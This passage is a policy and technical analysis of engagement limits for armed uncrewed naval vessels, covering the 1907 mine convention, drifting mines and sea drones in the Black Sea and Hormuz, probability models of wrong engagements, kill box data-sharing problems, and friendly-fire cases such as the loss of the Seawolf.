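Nasu and Letts explain that torpedoes got a stricter rule because engineers already knew how to make a torpedo harmless at the end of its run. The San Remo Manual restates the rule in modern terms.

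The convention also applies only in wars where every state fighting has joined it. Haines (2014), in *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, concludes that it has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, though it has influenced the customary law that binds states whether or not they sign. The Dutch record lists the United States and China as parties. Iran signed in 1907 but never ratified, and Russia and Ukraine are not listed. Any legal claim about mines in the Black Sea since 2022 or the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 therefore has to rest on customary law, whose exact content is easier to dispute than the treaty's one-hour limit.

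### Drifting mines and stray boats in the Black Sea

Moored mines began drifting across the western Black Sea within weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. By the end of March, Turkish and Romanian divers had destroyed several, including one near the Bosphorus. Russia said storms had torn Ukrainian mines from their anchors, while Ukraine accused Russia of setting mines adrift.

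That September a drifting mine damaged the Romanian minesweeper *Dmitrie Nicolescu* off Constanța. Whoever laid the mine, it should have been harmless by then under one of the first two rules in the 1907 convention. Either it had no self-neutralizing mechanism or the mechanism failed. The many mines that divers have destroyed are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because clearance teams blow up drifting mines without first checking whether they still work.

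Armed sea drones have gone astray too. In September 2022 an explosive boat, apparently Ukrainian, washed up near Sevastopol in Russian-occupied Crimea, with what looked like impact fuzes on its bow. In September 2025 fishermen found a Ukrainian Magura boat off Trabzon in Turkey and brought it to shore. That December the Romanian navy blew up a drifting Sea Baby, another type of Ukrainian sea drone, 36 nautical miles off Constanța because it was a danger to shipping.

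These three cases show that explosive boats get lost and reach neutral countries, in one case hundreds of miles from the front. People steered the boats remotely, so the cases are not failures of autonomous targeting. Ukraine has launched far more boats than have turned up on foreign coasts, but nobody has published enough figures to calculate how often they stray. It is also unclear whether these three had disarmed themselves, and the fishermen at Trabzon had no way of telling.

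### Mines in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

In the first three days of the war that began on February 28, Iran announced that it was closing the strait. According to Axios' *That sucker is open* (2026), Israeli and US officials say that the commander of the Revolutionary Guards' navy ordered his forces to lay mines in the main shipping lane. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Majid Takht-Ravanchi, denied that Iran was laying mines (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

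In April, US officials said Iran couldn't find all its own mines. The Week's *Strait of Hormuz opening delayed because Iran can't find its own mines* (2026), citing a New York Times report, describes how Iran laid mines haphazardly, without systematic records, and laid some in a way that let them drift. Later that month, Axios' *Iran deploys more mines in the Strait of Hormuz, sources say* (2026) reported that Iran had laid more mines.

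By late August, Axios reported, American forces had removed more than 200 mine-like objects from the main lane. US officials said 11 were real mines and only a few were properly deployed. These figures need some caution because the United States was a party to the war and wanted to reassure shipping companies. But an official trying to exaggerate the Navy's achievement would be unlikely to have volunteered that about 95% of the objects were not mines. It is unclear from the reports whether the mines that drifted had any mechanism to disarm them.

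On the day the U.S. military announced that it had cleared the lane, the Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant ships, still warned of drifting or uncharted mines in and near it (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz*). In November, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed daily that ships had hit mines, but naval experts doubted these claims (Stickings and Watkins, 2026, *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip*).

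A weapon that has disarmed itself can therefore still keep ships away if their captains don't know it is harmless. Finley, Toropin and McHugh's *Mine warfare and mind games* (2026) has a quotation to this effect in its headline: "You just have to make people believe that you've laid mines." Armed vessels whose permission has expired could also keep ships away, unless the navy revealed its time limits.

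Just Security's *Mined and Blockaded*, a legal analysis from April, argues that Iran broke the 1907 rules by failing to take precautions, announce the danger areas or make the mines harmless. It cites the one-hour rule but doesn't address the fact that Iran never ratified the convention. Its better argument relies on the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling that the United States had violated customary law by mining Nicaraguan harbours without notice. If the reports about Iran's missing records are accurate, Iran could not have given proper notice.

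### Whether a drifting armed vessel counts as a mine

The 1907 convention covers "automatic contact mines" and torpedoes, and on a literal reading an armed vessel is neither. The San Remo Manual defines a mine more broadly as an explosive device laid in the water to sink ships or keep them out of an area. Nasu and Letts think it is uncertain whether even this definition covers a vessel with explosives built into it.

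They suggest that whether a boat counts as a torpedo, and so must become harmless after a miss, will probably depend on what its designers intended. A boat built for a single attack would count, but one that the navy means to recover and reuse would not. They add that a reading based on the rule's purpose could cover reusable vessels too, since those can also endanger innocent ships. It is also hard to say when a boat that steers itself has missed, because it may pass behind its target, turn round and try again an hour later.

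If uncrewed vessels count as warships, the mine and torpedo rules apply only to any mines or torpedoes they carry, not to the vessels themselves. Under US Navy doctrine, a warship's commander and crew can be elsewhere. According to the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025), that edition accepts this in principle but treats the expendable explosive boats in the Black Sea as weapons. But the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* reports considerable opposition among experts revising the San Remo Manual to counting certain uncrewed systems as warships.

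*From technology to law* goes furthest, arguing that a vessel with nobody aboard cannot be a warship and that armed sea drones are closer to mines. It proposes that future law require an uncrewed vessel to neutralize itself within one hour after its operator loses control or oversight of it. A similar rule would apply to a fully autonomous vessel that loses contact with its headquarters, and a one-way attack boat would have to neutralize itself if it missed its target.

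This proposal would remove most of the danger from stray boats. It would barely restrict remotely steered ones, since an operator who has lost the link can't attack with them anyway. But it would amount to a ban on using autonomous vessels where communications are denied, because a vessel moving at 10 knots could travel only 10 nautical miles after its last contact before it had to disarm. Navies that want these vessels because they can work out of contact are very unlikely to agree.

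A narrower rule would start the one-hour period when the vessel can no longer enforce its own limits, for example because its engine has stopped, its position error has grown larger than its permitted area or its clock has failed. A boat with impact fuzes that drifts without power is as dangerous to a passing ship as a mine that has broken its cable, and there is little reason to treat it more leniently because it was once under power. But applying the one-hour rule to a vessel that is still under way, with a sound position fix and a valid permission, would require states to decide that a commander who has set limits and lost contact has also lost control.

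## How the limits combine over a three-day patrol

A vessel that has its exact position and the correct time, and stays within every limit, can still attack the wrong ship if its software classifies a bystander inside the permitted area as a target. A short formula shows how the frequency of such attacks depends on all the limits together.

### Expected wrong engagements

A vessel that searches a strip of width W at speed v for a time T covers an area of W × v × T. If there are d bystanders per unit of area, and the software mistakes a fraction p of those it meets for targets, the expected number of wrong engagements is:

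E = p × d × W × v × T

A vessel that patrols for 72 hours at 10 knots, with sensors covering a strip 10 nautical miles wide, searches 7,200 square nautical miles. With one bystander per 100 square nautical miles, it meets 72 of them on average. If p, the chance that it attacks a bystander it meets, is 1%, it attacks an average of 0.72 bystanders per patrol. These inputs are illustrative. The density is a round number, and the real value of p could easily be ten times higher or lower.

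E is an average over many patrols. To get the chance that one patrol goes wrong, divide the patrol into n short stretches, each with a chance E/n of an error. The chance of no error in any of them is (1 − E/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−E) as the stretches get shorter. The chance of at least one wrong engagement is therefore:

1 − exp(−E)

For E = 0.72, the chance of an error is 51%. The calculation uses the Poisson distribution, which describes how many times a rare event happens if each occurrence is independent. In an emptier sea, with one bystander per 2,000 square nautical miles, the same vessel would meet 3.6 bystanders, so E would be 0.036 and the chance of an error would be 3.5%.

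The area limit affects d, because the commander can choose quieter water. It doesn't necessarily reduce the area searched, since a vessel confined to a box 60 nautical miles on a side will cover the whole box twice in 72 hours. The time limit affects T, and the limit on target class affects p through the target profile. W and v depend mainly on the vessel's sensors and engine. The engagement cap isn't in the formula, because it doesn't prevent a first mistake.

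Because the terms multiply, a weak limit can cancel out a strict one. If the software mistook one bystander in five for a target, the emptier sea would be as dangerous as the busy one, with the same E of 0.72.

### Traffic in the Taiwan Strait and the Philippine Sea

Most large merchant ships carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) uses these signals to count ships in six major sea passages. ONS's *Ship crossings through global maritime passages* reports that the Strait of Dover was the busiest of the six in 2023, with around 1,300 crossings a week. *Ship Traffic in Critical Maritime Passages*, from the ONS Data Science Campus, lists the Taiwan Strait among the six, so it must have had fewer. Ships still pass through it tens of thousands of times a year, and even 20,000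 passages would be about 385 a week.

The density of ships in a strait is the number passing per hour divided by the product of their speed and the strait's width. The Taiwan Strait is roughly 100 nautical miles wide. If ships pass through at 12 knots, 1,300 a week gives one ship per 155 square nautical miles, and 385 a week gives one per 520. For the three-day patrol, E is between 0.14 and 0.46, and the chance of a wrong engagement is between 13% and 37%.

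These figures are probably too low because they count only ships that pass through, leaving out ferries crossing the strait, ships waiting off ports, and most fishing boats, many of which carry no transponder. AMTI's *A New Normal for the China Coast Guard at Kinmen and Matsu*, an analysis of Chinese patrols around two Taiwanese island groups, treats its AIS counts as only a baseline because the data have gaps. With two uncounted boats for every counted ship at the upper figure, E would be 1.4 and the chance of an error would be 75%.

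The open Philippine Sea, east of Taiwan, has no narrow entrance where crossings could be counted in the same way. The World Bank (2021) provides a global grid of AIS positions, based on hourly reports from January 2015 to February 2021. The grid counts positions rather than ships, so a ship at anchor adds to the total every hour. The period spans about 54,000 hours, and each cell near the equator covers 0.09 square nautical miles. If every ship reported once an hour, a sea with one ship per 2,000 square nautical miles would average 2.4 positions per cell, compared with about 49 for one ship per 100. A planner could use the grid to check the density of a proposed area. The figure of one per 2,000 is still an unchecked guess about the emptier parts of the Philippine Sea.

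The water close to Taiwan's Pacific coast is probably busier. gCaptain's *China Mounts Fresh Campaign to Encircle Taiwan With Patrols* reports Chinese state media's claim that government ships "inspected" 198 passing vessels on a five-day voyage around the island. If those ships averaged 10 knots and could spot vessels up to 10 nautical miles away on each side, the count implies about one vessel per 120 square nautical miles. This is weak evidence because the route may have included busy water west of Taiwan and China had a political reason to report a large number.

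A crisis would also move the traffic. In August 2022 China closed areas around Taiwan for military exercises, and some companies sent their ships along the east coast to avoid the strait, according to *When the Strait came to a halt*. If 650 ships a week moved into a lane 50 nautical miles wide off that coast, the lane would hold one ship per 155 square nautical miles, and a commander who had chosen the area for its empty water would face 13 times the expected errors. An autonomous vessel that had already lost contact would keep the area it was given.

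### Few warships among many merchant ships

If the sea also held one enemy warship per 3,600 square nautical miles, the vessel would meet two on average. If it recognized 90% of them, it would make an average of 1.8 correct attacks and 0.72 wrong ones in the busy sea. About 29% of its attacks would therefore be on bystanders, even though the software is wrong about only 1% of the bystanders it meets.

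The percentages differ because the vessel meets 36 bystanders for every warship. The fraction of matches that are wrong depends heavily on this ratio:

| Warships met in the busy sea | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Share of matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 0.72 | 4% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.72 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 80% |

A manufacturer could truthfully describe the software in all three rows as 99% accurate on merchant ships. Yet in the last row, if nothing else is known about a ship that the software has matched, it is probably a merchant ship.

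This makes an uncertain sighting more dangerous than it looks. If the enemy fleet stays in port, the vessel will make as many wrong matches as before and no correct ones, and it has no way to detect this from the matches alone. In the emptier sea, with two warships to find, only 2% of matches would be wrong, so the choice of area affects the reliability of a match more than most software improvements could.

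### A cap of one attack

Suppose the commander permits a single attack in the busy sea. The vessel identifies something as a target on 92% of patrols, and the first such match is wrong 29% of the time. The vessel therefore attacks a wrong target on 26% of patrols, a correct one on 66%, and nothing on the other 8%.

The cap reduces the expected number of wrong engagements from 0.72 to 0.26, but it also reduces the expected number of correct attacks from 1.8 to 0.66. Because both fall in the same proportion, any given attack is as likely to be wrong as before. A higher cap offers much less protection. The chance of at least one wrong engagement is 51% with no cap, 48% with a cap of three and 41% with a cap of two.

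The cap is more valuable if the commander's estimate of p is wrong. If the software mistakes 10% of bystanders for targets instead of 1%, an uncapped vessel with enough missiles will attack about seven bystanders in three days. With a cap of one, it can attack only one. Since nobody can test the software against every type of ship in every kind of weather, this is probably the best argument for a cap. Unlike the other limits, the cap doesn't depend on the commander knowing anything about the traffic or the software.

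### What tighter limits cost in missed targets

To work out how many warships a stricter target profile would miss, engineers use a receiver operating characteristic, a curve that shows how many false matches come with each level of recognition. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, used a simple version. If s is the share of true targets that the sensor recognizes, the share of false targets that it accepts is:

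p = s / ((1 − c)s + c)

A higher c means a better sensor. They set c at 100, which would allow only 50% recognition at a false match rate (p) of 1%. The vessel in the example achieves 90% recognition at that rate, so its c is 891. With c still at 891, cutting p to 0.25% would reduce recognition to 69%.

The next table compares several changes to the busy-sea patrol. The alternative area is farther from a shipping lane and has half as many bystanders and a quarter fewer warships. These proportions are also illustrative assumptions.

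| Change | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Correct attacks lost per wrong one avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 0.72 | |
| 36 hours instead of 72 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 2.5 |
| Area away from the lane | 1.35 | 0.36 | 1.3 |
| Stricter profile | 1.38 | 0.18 | 0.8 |
| Cap of one | 0.66 | 0.26 | 2.5 |
| Cap of one and stricter profile | 0.70 | 0.09 | 1.8 |

Cutting the time and capping the attacks lose the most correct attacks for each error avoided, because they remove correct and mistaken attacks alike. A shorter time limit also stops attacks based on old orders. Changing the area or the profile can remove more bystanders than targets, but the returns diminish. Cutting p again, to 0.1%, would reduce recognition to 47% and lose about four correct attacks for each further error avoided.

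The last two rows show how the limits interact. Without a cap, the stricter profile reduces correct attacks by 0.42. With a cap of one, it slightly increases them, from 0.66 to 0.70, even though the vessel recognizes fewer warships. This is because a vessel with one permitted attack loses its chance at a warship if it uses that attack on a freighter. A commander who sets a low cap should therefore also require a stricter match.

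### Models of wide-area search munitions

Researchers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology worked on the same problem in the early 2000s for LOCAAS and similar munitions. These would search over land, and each would attack only once, in effect a cap of one attack.

Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, multiplied the density of false targets by the chance of attacking each one to get a false target attack rate, which is p × d in the formula above. If the munition searches an area A for one target placed at random, and α is that rate, the chance that it reaches the target before attacking something else is:

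(1 − exp(−αA)) / αA

Jacques found that in a search of 50 square kilometres, the chance of success began to fall rapidly once the rate of false attacks passed 0.01 per square kilometre. The rate in the patrol example's busy sea is about 340 times lower, but over three days the vessel searches nearly 500 times as much area, which more than offsets the lower rate. The expected number of false attacks is 0.72 for the patrol, compared with 0.5 at Jacques's threshold.

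Kish and colleagues then asked how strict the sensor should be if a planner limits the chance of a false attack. In one example, a munition searches for a single target and passes 25 false ones on average. With no such limit, the best setting gives a 54% chance of attacking the target and a 32% chance of attacking a false one. Limiting the chance of a false attack to 20% reduces the chance of attacking the target only to 48%. The drop is small because a stricter sensor is less likely to waste the only warhead, as in the last row of the table.

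Another of their examples shows the problem with large search areas. The munition starts from a reported position and searches outward to ten times the standard deviation of the position error. With a fixed sensor setting, limiting the chance of a false attack to 20% leaves it with less than a 6% chance of attacking the target, down from 62%. A circle of three standard deviations would contain the target 99% of the time and include less than a tenth of the false targets, so searching farther out adds many false targets and little chance of finding the real one. Performance improved substantially when the researchers let the setting change during the search, because the munition could then stop attacking beyond a certain distance, which in effect set a better area limit.

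A changing setting can also increase the risk to bystanders. Without a limit on false attacks, the best strategy in two of their scenarios was to accept weaker matches as time ran out, a tactic they call "go for broke". This makes sense for a munition that will be lost anyway, but a surface vessel can return with its missiles, so its designers have no good reason to let it accept weaker matches near the end of its permission.

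Of these models, the closest to an armed vessel covers craft with several warheads. Decker (2004), in *Decision Factors for Cooperative Multiple Warhead UAV Target Classification and Attack*, derived general formulas for such craft, and Kish (2005), in *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles*, extended the work to conditions that change during the mission. Kish writes that the results also apply to water vehicles. In one of his examples, a commander wants at least a 50% chance of attacking the target and less than a 30% chance of attacking a false target, but no number of warheads achieves both. In a second example, extra warheads add little if the planner keeps the chance of a false attack below 20%, because the first mistake already breaks the limit. This supports a low cap on attacks when a commander tolerates little error, because the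 attacks given up would have been mostly unusable.

Kish also assumes that the craft can trade speed for accuracy, with c doubling when it searches half as much area per hour. At 5 knots instead of 10, the patrol vessel would meet half as many ships and misidentify about half as large a share of them, which would reduce E from 0.72 to 0.18. It would also make half as many correct attacks.

These models differ from a patrol at sea in important ways. Their targets and false targets stay still, and their missions are short. *Cooperative Control Simulation Validation Using Applied Probability Theory* (Schulz, 2003) describes a planned munition of this type with an endurance of 45 minutes; a 72-hour patrol is 96 times as long. Kish counts decoys and objects of little value, as well as civilians, as false targets. An attack on a decoy wastes a warhead but may hurt nobody, so a 20% chance of a false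 attack in these models does not mean a 20% chance of killing bystanders.

### Moving ships

The basic formula uses only the vessel's own speed, as if all other ships were at anchor. It therefore gives an E of zero for a drifting vessel, even though other ships would come to it. If traffic moves at 15 knots in random directions, a drifting vessel with the same sensors will meet 108 bystanders in 72 hours, which makes E 1.08 and the chance of a wrong engagement 66%.

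For a vessel moving at 10 knots through the same traffic, the correct speed is the other ships' average speed relative to the vessel, which is about 17 knots. Using it raises E from 0.72 to 1.2 and the chance of an error from 51% to 70%, a larger change than many sensor improvements would make. The correction also applies to moving warships, so the vessel finds more targets too. Slowing down to save fuel or improve recognition reduces encounters less than the basic formula implies.

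### Meeting the same ship again

A vessel that covers its box twice may meet the same anchored fishing boat twice. If the software always classifies that boat the same way, the second meeting adds no risk. The box holds 36 bystanders in the busy sea, so if all were anchored, E would be 0.36 rather than 0.72.

Repeated checks raise the risk of a false match if the software's answer changes with the light, the waves or the angle. Suppose a freighter stays within range for an hour and the software checks it once a minute. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one in the hour would be 45%. Testers therefore need to report whether an error rate is per image or per ship, because a weapon could pass a test at 1% per image and still be unsafe on patrol. Requiring several matches in a row would help, as long as the errors are independent.

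### Errors that go together

Mistakes by different munitions about the same object are often not independent. Jacques gives an example with three types of false target, which a munition mistakes for real ones 5%, 10% and 20% of the time. The average, weighted by how common each type is, is 10%. If one munition has already mistaken an object for a real target, the chance that a second will too is 14.5%, because the object is more likely to be of the type most often mistaken.

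The effect could be much stronger at sea. Suppose 2% of bystanders are ferries built much like landing ships, and the software mistakes half of these for targets but no other bystanders. The average p is still 1%. If errors were independent, a second check would reduce it to 0.01%. With the ferries, it falls only to 0.5%, which is 50 times as high.

Jacques's results for a second check assume that the two checks make errors independently. In simulations of two munitions with a high false target attack rate, requiring the second to confirm each target raised the chance of success from 20% to 49%. At a low rate, confirmation slightly lowered the chance of success, because the second munition sometimes rejected a real target. He recommends planning search paths so that munitions approach an object from different directions, which makes them less likely to repeat an error. A single armed vessel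 could make a similar second check by circling a doubtful ship or by comparing its radar with a camera. Neither method would help much with a ferry that looks like a landing ship from every side.

### Crowded lanes and enemies who use them

Because shipping is clustered, a patrol sent to a random place would often find almost no ships, so it is less likely to make an error than if the same average density were spread evenly. But a commander looking for warships will often choose busy water. If the vessel spends its whole patrol in a lane with five times the average density, the basic formula gives an E of 3.6, and the chance of an error is 97%.

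An enemy captain could increase the share of wrong attacks by sailing in the lane with his naval radar off. If that cut recognition from 90% to 30% in a lane with five times the traffic, the vessel would make 0.6 correct attacks and 3.6 wrong ones, so 86% of its attacks would be wrong. Loosening the target profile to find the warship would cause even more wrong attacks. The commander could exclude the lane instead, but the enemy would then have a safe route through the area.

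### Many vessels at once

A 3.5% chance of a wrong engagement may seem acceptable to the commander of one vessel in the emptier sea. A navy that sends out 50 such vessels should expect about 1.8 wrong engagements, with an 83% chance of at least one. The same is true of one vessel that makes 50 patrols.

To keep the fleet's chance of a mistake below 5%, the navy would need software that mistakes no more than about one bystander in 3,500 for a target. Proving this by testing would be hard because, even with no errors, testers would need about 10,500 independent encounters to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. The ships in the test would also have to resemble those in the patrol area.

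Capping each vessel at one attack hardly helps when each is unlikely to make one mistake. In a sea with no enemy warships, the cap would reduce the fleet's expected errors from 1.80 to 1.77. It would also still allow up to 50 wrong engagements, which matters because all the vessels probably run the same software. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the software has a flaw that makes it mistake 10% of bystanders for targets, and that it otherwise makes no mistakes. The average is still 1.8 wrong engagements, but there is a 90% chance of none and a 10% chance of about 18. The cap would only reduce the 18 to about 15.

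A cap of three for the whole fleet would prevent that, but the vessels would have to exchange messages about every attack, which they can't do when communications are denied. The commander could get the same guarantee without any messages by allowing three vessels one attack each and the other 47 none.

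## Setting, sharing and changing the limits

A commander could cap a fleet of 50 vessels at three attacks by allowing three vessels one attack each and the rest none, as long as technicians load the correct orders into each vessel. A vessel's limits start as one officer's intention and pass through perhaps half a dozen people before they become numbers in its software. The crew of any friendly ship, submarine or aircraft that might meet the vessel then needs to know the limits too.

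### From the commander's intent to the vessel's software

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt 2023) summarizes a paper that Australia gave the UN expert group in 2019 on how it controls its weapons. Law and policy constrain the design, testers look for the weapon's limitations, and the government approves each deployment. Targeting permissions, operating parameters and rules of engagement come at the last stage, the decision to employ the weapon. Australia also requires a record of these decisions that investigators can examine.

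Engagement limits belong mostly to that last stage. Navies probably divide the work in different ways, but someone has to carry out each of these steps:

| Step | A possible mistake | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The commander states the intent | Asks for attacks on "landing ships" and forgets the ferries carrying tanks | Planners, by asking about particular ships |
| Planners turn it into limits | Draw the box around a sighting that is six hours old | Intelligence staff, if they see the final box |
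| A lawyer reviews the limits | Considers today's shipping, although the vessel will arrive in four days | The approving officer |
| A senior officer approves them | Signs a summary that omits a late change | A planner who compares the signed and final versions |
| Programmers encode them | Enter a corner of the box wrongly | Someone who plots the encoded box on a chart |
| Technicians load the file | Load yesterday's version | A second technician who reads back its date and number |
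| Staff notify friendly forces | Leave out a submarine | Whoever keeps the list of acknowledgements |

Encoding mistakes can be very simple. Suppose the southern edge of a 60-nautical-mile box lies at 22 degrees 30 minutes north and the northern edge at 23 degrees 30 minutes. A programmer who types 22.30 and 23.30 into software that expects decimal degrees moves the box 12 nautical miles south, because 30 minutes is 0.5 degrees, not 0.3. A fifth of the box then covers water that nobody approved, and the vessel will operate there just as it does in the rest of the box.

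Several checks help only if they are independent. If three people work independently and each catches four errors in five, one error in 125 will get past all of them. But if all three compare the file with a typed order that contains the mistake, they will all miss it. The last check should therefore go back to the commander, who could look at a chart drawn from the loaded file and a list of sample ships the vessel would or would not attack.

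The last step is the hardest to check, because a crew that never receives a notice has no reason to ask for it. Staff can require every recipient to acknowledge the notice, but a submarine on patrol may not be able to reply without revealing itself.

### Fifteen years of kill boxes that the computers could not send

The US military has tried for decades to share one kind of limit, the kill box, and has published an unusually frank account of the difficulties. Planners in South Korea and West Germany drew the first kill boxes in the late 1970s to coordinate attacks by aircraft, helicopters and artillery. In the 1991 Gulf War the boxes were about 30 nautical miles on a side.

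By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the term "kill box" had two meanings. According to *Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008), the procedures called every cell of the map grid a kill box, but aircraft attacked only in "open" ones. Controllers could tell a pilot to go to a kill box to refuel. A 2005 manual was meant to end the confusion by reserving the term for areas of attack. It also introduced two colours, blue for boxes that allowed attacks only from the air and purple for boxes that combined air attacks with artillery fire.

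The manual was written on the assumption that the military's computer systems would be updated to handle kill boxes. *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022) reports that the Pentagon's information systems agency did add a code for kill boxes, KILLBX, to the 2006 version of the standard message format. But the Air Force's planning system, which produces the order telling all forces how the airspace is divided, never adopted that version. In 2007 the Air Force decided to replace the system, so it did not pay for the upgrade. The replacement had still not arrived in 2022.

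In the fall of 2020 the Army and Air Force doctrine centres asked for a review of whether units could carry out the manual on the systems they had. The review found that units couldn't follow the 2014 and 2018 versions as written, because the format in use lacked the KILLBX code. Units had been using local workarounds. The writers had published both versions without testing them on fielded systems, and didn't know about the problem. An earlier working group had been more careful in 2008, when it refused to base the manual on new software that wasn't ready, but the missing code was already a problem.

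A 2021 test, with live trials in December on command systems from all four services, produced a way to describe a kill box in the old format. It also confirmed that staff at every level still had to track by hand whether attacks were allowed in each box and who could use the airspace above it. Fillman and DeFore recommend that every box appear on the airspace order, which in past large operations may have changed up to 12 times a day. The revised manual, the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022), has restricted distribution, so outsiders can't judge how well the solution works.

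Neither article describes an accident caused by these problems, and good staff work may have prevented any. But the people sharing these boxes belonged to one country's forces and could usually talk to one another. An uncrewed vessel out of contact for three days could miss 36 changes to the order. If headquarters closed the vessel's box on the first evening, the vessel would still treat it as open, while staff tracking the boxes by hand might record it as closed. The 2021 test included the Navy's E-2C radar plane but no uncrewed vessel.

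Differences between commands add to the difficulty. US Forces Korea kept its own version of the procedure in 2008, in which colours stood for altitudes. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that, under the Pentagon's plans for the new command, each service will also set up a component command. The new headquarters could impose one format for engagement limits on every component, or each component could develop its own.

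### The loss of the *Seawolf*

On October 3, 1944, the American submarine *Seawolf* was carrying supplies and 17 Army passengers to the Philippine island of Samar. That morning it exchanged radar recognition signals with another American submarine. Soon afterwards a Japanese submarine torpedoed the destroyer escort *Shelton*, and another destroyer escort, the *Rowell*, began hunting for the attacker.

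The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Seawolf I (SS-197)* reports that a plane from an American carrier saw a submarine diving and bombed it, although the Navy had reserved those waters as a safety zone for its own submarines. The *Rowell* went to the spot, found the submarine by sonar, and fired hedgehogs, small bombs that a ship throws ahead of itself. Debris rose after the second attack. Nobody heard from the *Seawolf* again, and all 100 people aboard died.

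According to an article that the forum user skirich (2019) reposted, surface ships could not attack any submarine in the zone unless they had positively identified it as an enemy. The *Rowell*'s captain knew that he was in a safety lane. But the *Seawolf* was behind schedule, word of the delay had not reached him, and he believed that no American submarine was nearby.

The submarine had tried to signal by sound. The Navy Department Library's *Seawolf (SS 197)* describes long dashes and dots that, the *Rowell* reported, bore no resemblance to the recognition signals in use. Wittmer and Hinman's *The Loss of USS Seawolf (SS-197)* adds that the *Rowell*'s war diary calls the signal "a continuous dash". The *Rowell*'s captain took it for an attempt to jam his sonar. Accounts differ on whether the Navy censured him afterwards.

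The Navy says only that friendly fire may have sunk the *Seawolf*, and doesn't rule out an accident aboard or an attack that the Japanese didn't record. But the circumstantial evidence for friendly fire is strong. The Japanese submarine that sank the *Shelton* got home, and Japanese records contain no attack that would explain the loss of the *Seawolf*. When headquarters ordered the four American submarines in the area to report their positions, only the *Seawolf* failed to answer.

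The safety zone was still in force when the *Rowell* attacked, but the captain had relied on an outdated schedule and was wrong about who was inside it. The danger is greater when the protected area moves along a schedule. For example, friendly forces might have to hold fire within 50 nautical miles of a submarine's planned position. If the submarine was due to travel at 10 knots but is stuck in place, it will be outside the protected area after five hours.

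The rule for the lane allowed attacks on identified enemies, so that Japanese submarines could not use the lane as a refuge. An autonomous weapon with a flat ban on attacking submarines there would not have attacked the *Seawolf*, because it could not have made an exception. But software that followed the real rule and treated an incorrect recognition signal as proof of an enemy would have made the same mistake as the captain. A weapon that lost contact before headquarters created the lane would not have received the rule.

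Orloff's *Analysis of Fratricide in United States Naval Surface and Submarine Forces* (1999) counts four of the 52 American submarines lost in the Second World War as friendly fire losses, two of them to their own circling torpedoes. Orloff found that many friendly fire incidents began with staff mistakes days or weeks earlier. In February 1940 a German bomber attacked a group of German destroyers because the naval command had not told the air force about them until after the bombers took off. Two destroyers and almost 600 men were lost. Many of the men died when one ship hit what was probably a mine during the rescue.

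In August 1944 British staff failed to tell other commands that minesweepers were returning to work off Le Havre. British aircraft attacked the ships, killing 78 men. The flight leader thought the ships were probably friendly and twice questioned the order, but headquarters insisted. An autonomous weapon cut off from communications could not send headquarters such a query.

### Changing the limits during a mission

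If a vessel can still receive an occasional message, its commander can correct some of these mistakes after it leaves. Navies say little publicly about how they would do this with armed uncrewed vessels, but there are four obvious methods, which fail in different ways.

| Method | Effect of jamming | Effect of a forged message | Effect of losing the control ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled contact windows, when vessel and commander exchange messages | The vessel keeps its old limits until the next window | Could change any limit | Nobody answers unless another ship has the schedule |
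| One-way broadcasts, which the vessel receives without replying | A stop order may not arrive, and the sender can't tell | Could disarm or release every vessel listening | None, if the transmitter is ashore |
| Expiring authority | Attacks stop when the authority runs out | Could extend the authority | Attacks stop when the authority runs out |
| Rules that tighten when contact is lost | The enemy can force the tighter rules | False contact could keep the looser rules in force | The rules tighten, as with jamming |

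Contact windows limit how often a vessel has to transmit and reveal itself. But an enemy who learns the schedule has to jam only during those windows, which is 20 minutes a day if the vessel opens a ten-minute window twice a day. The commander can prevent this by setting the vessel's contact times before departure so that they look random to anyone else.

Navies already broadcast to submerged submarines on very low radio frequencies. The data rate is low, but a stop order needs only a few characters, and the sender can repeat it for hours. However, the sender never learns whether it arrived. In January 1945 the American salvage ship *Extractor* was sent an order to turn back, but the message was too garbled to decode, and the ship did not ask for a repeat, to keep radio silence. The next day the American submarine *Guardfish* mistook the ship for a Japanese submarine and sank it, killing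 six men. As with the *Seawolf*, the zone's rules required positive identification before an attack, according to Orloff.

A vessel that hears nothing can't tell whether the enemy is jamming a stop order or nobody has sent one. Expiring authority solves this by making silence mean stop, which also limits the damage if a ceasefire comes while the vessel is out of contact. The commander then has to decide how much silence to tolerate. Suppose a vessel on a three-day patrol has a contact window every 12 hours, and each has a 30% chance of failing because of weather or faulty equipment:

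| Authority lasts just over | Missed windows in a row that end it | Chance that it lapses during the patrol |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 1 | 83% |
| 24 hours | 2 | 27% |
| 36 hours | 3 | 6% |

Extending the authority from 12 to 36 hours makes the vessel far more dependable, but it may then attack based on a judgement that is a day older. The percentages also hold only if failures are independent, and an enemy who can jam one window can probably jam the next two. In that case, the longer authority only delays the lapse.

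The fourth method tightens the limits in steps the longer a vessel is out of contact, rather than withdrawing all permission at once. While in contact, the vessel might be allowed three attacks on warships and landing ships anywhere in its box. After six hours without contact, it might be allowed one attack, on warships only, in the half of the box farthest from the shipping lane. After 24 hours, it could only observe. An enemy would gain something from brief jamming, but less than if any loss of contact disarmed the vessel.

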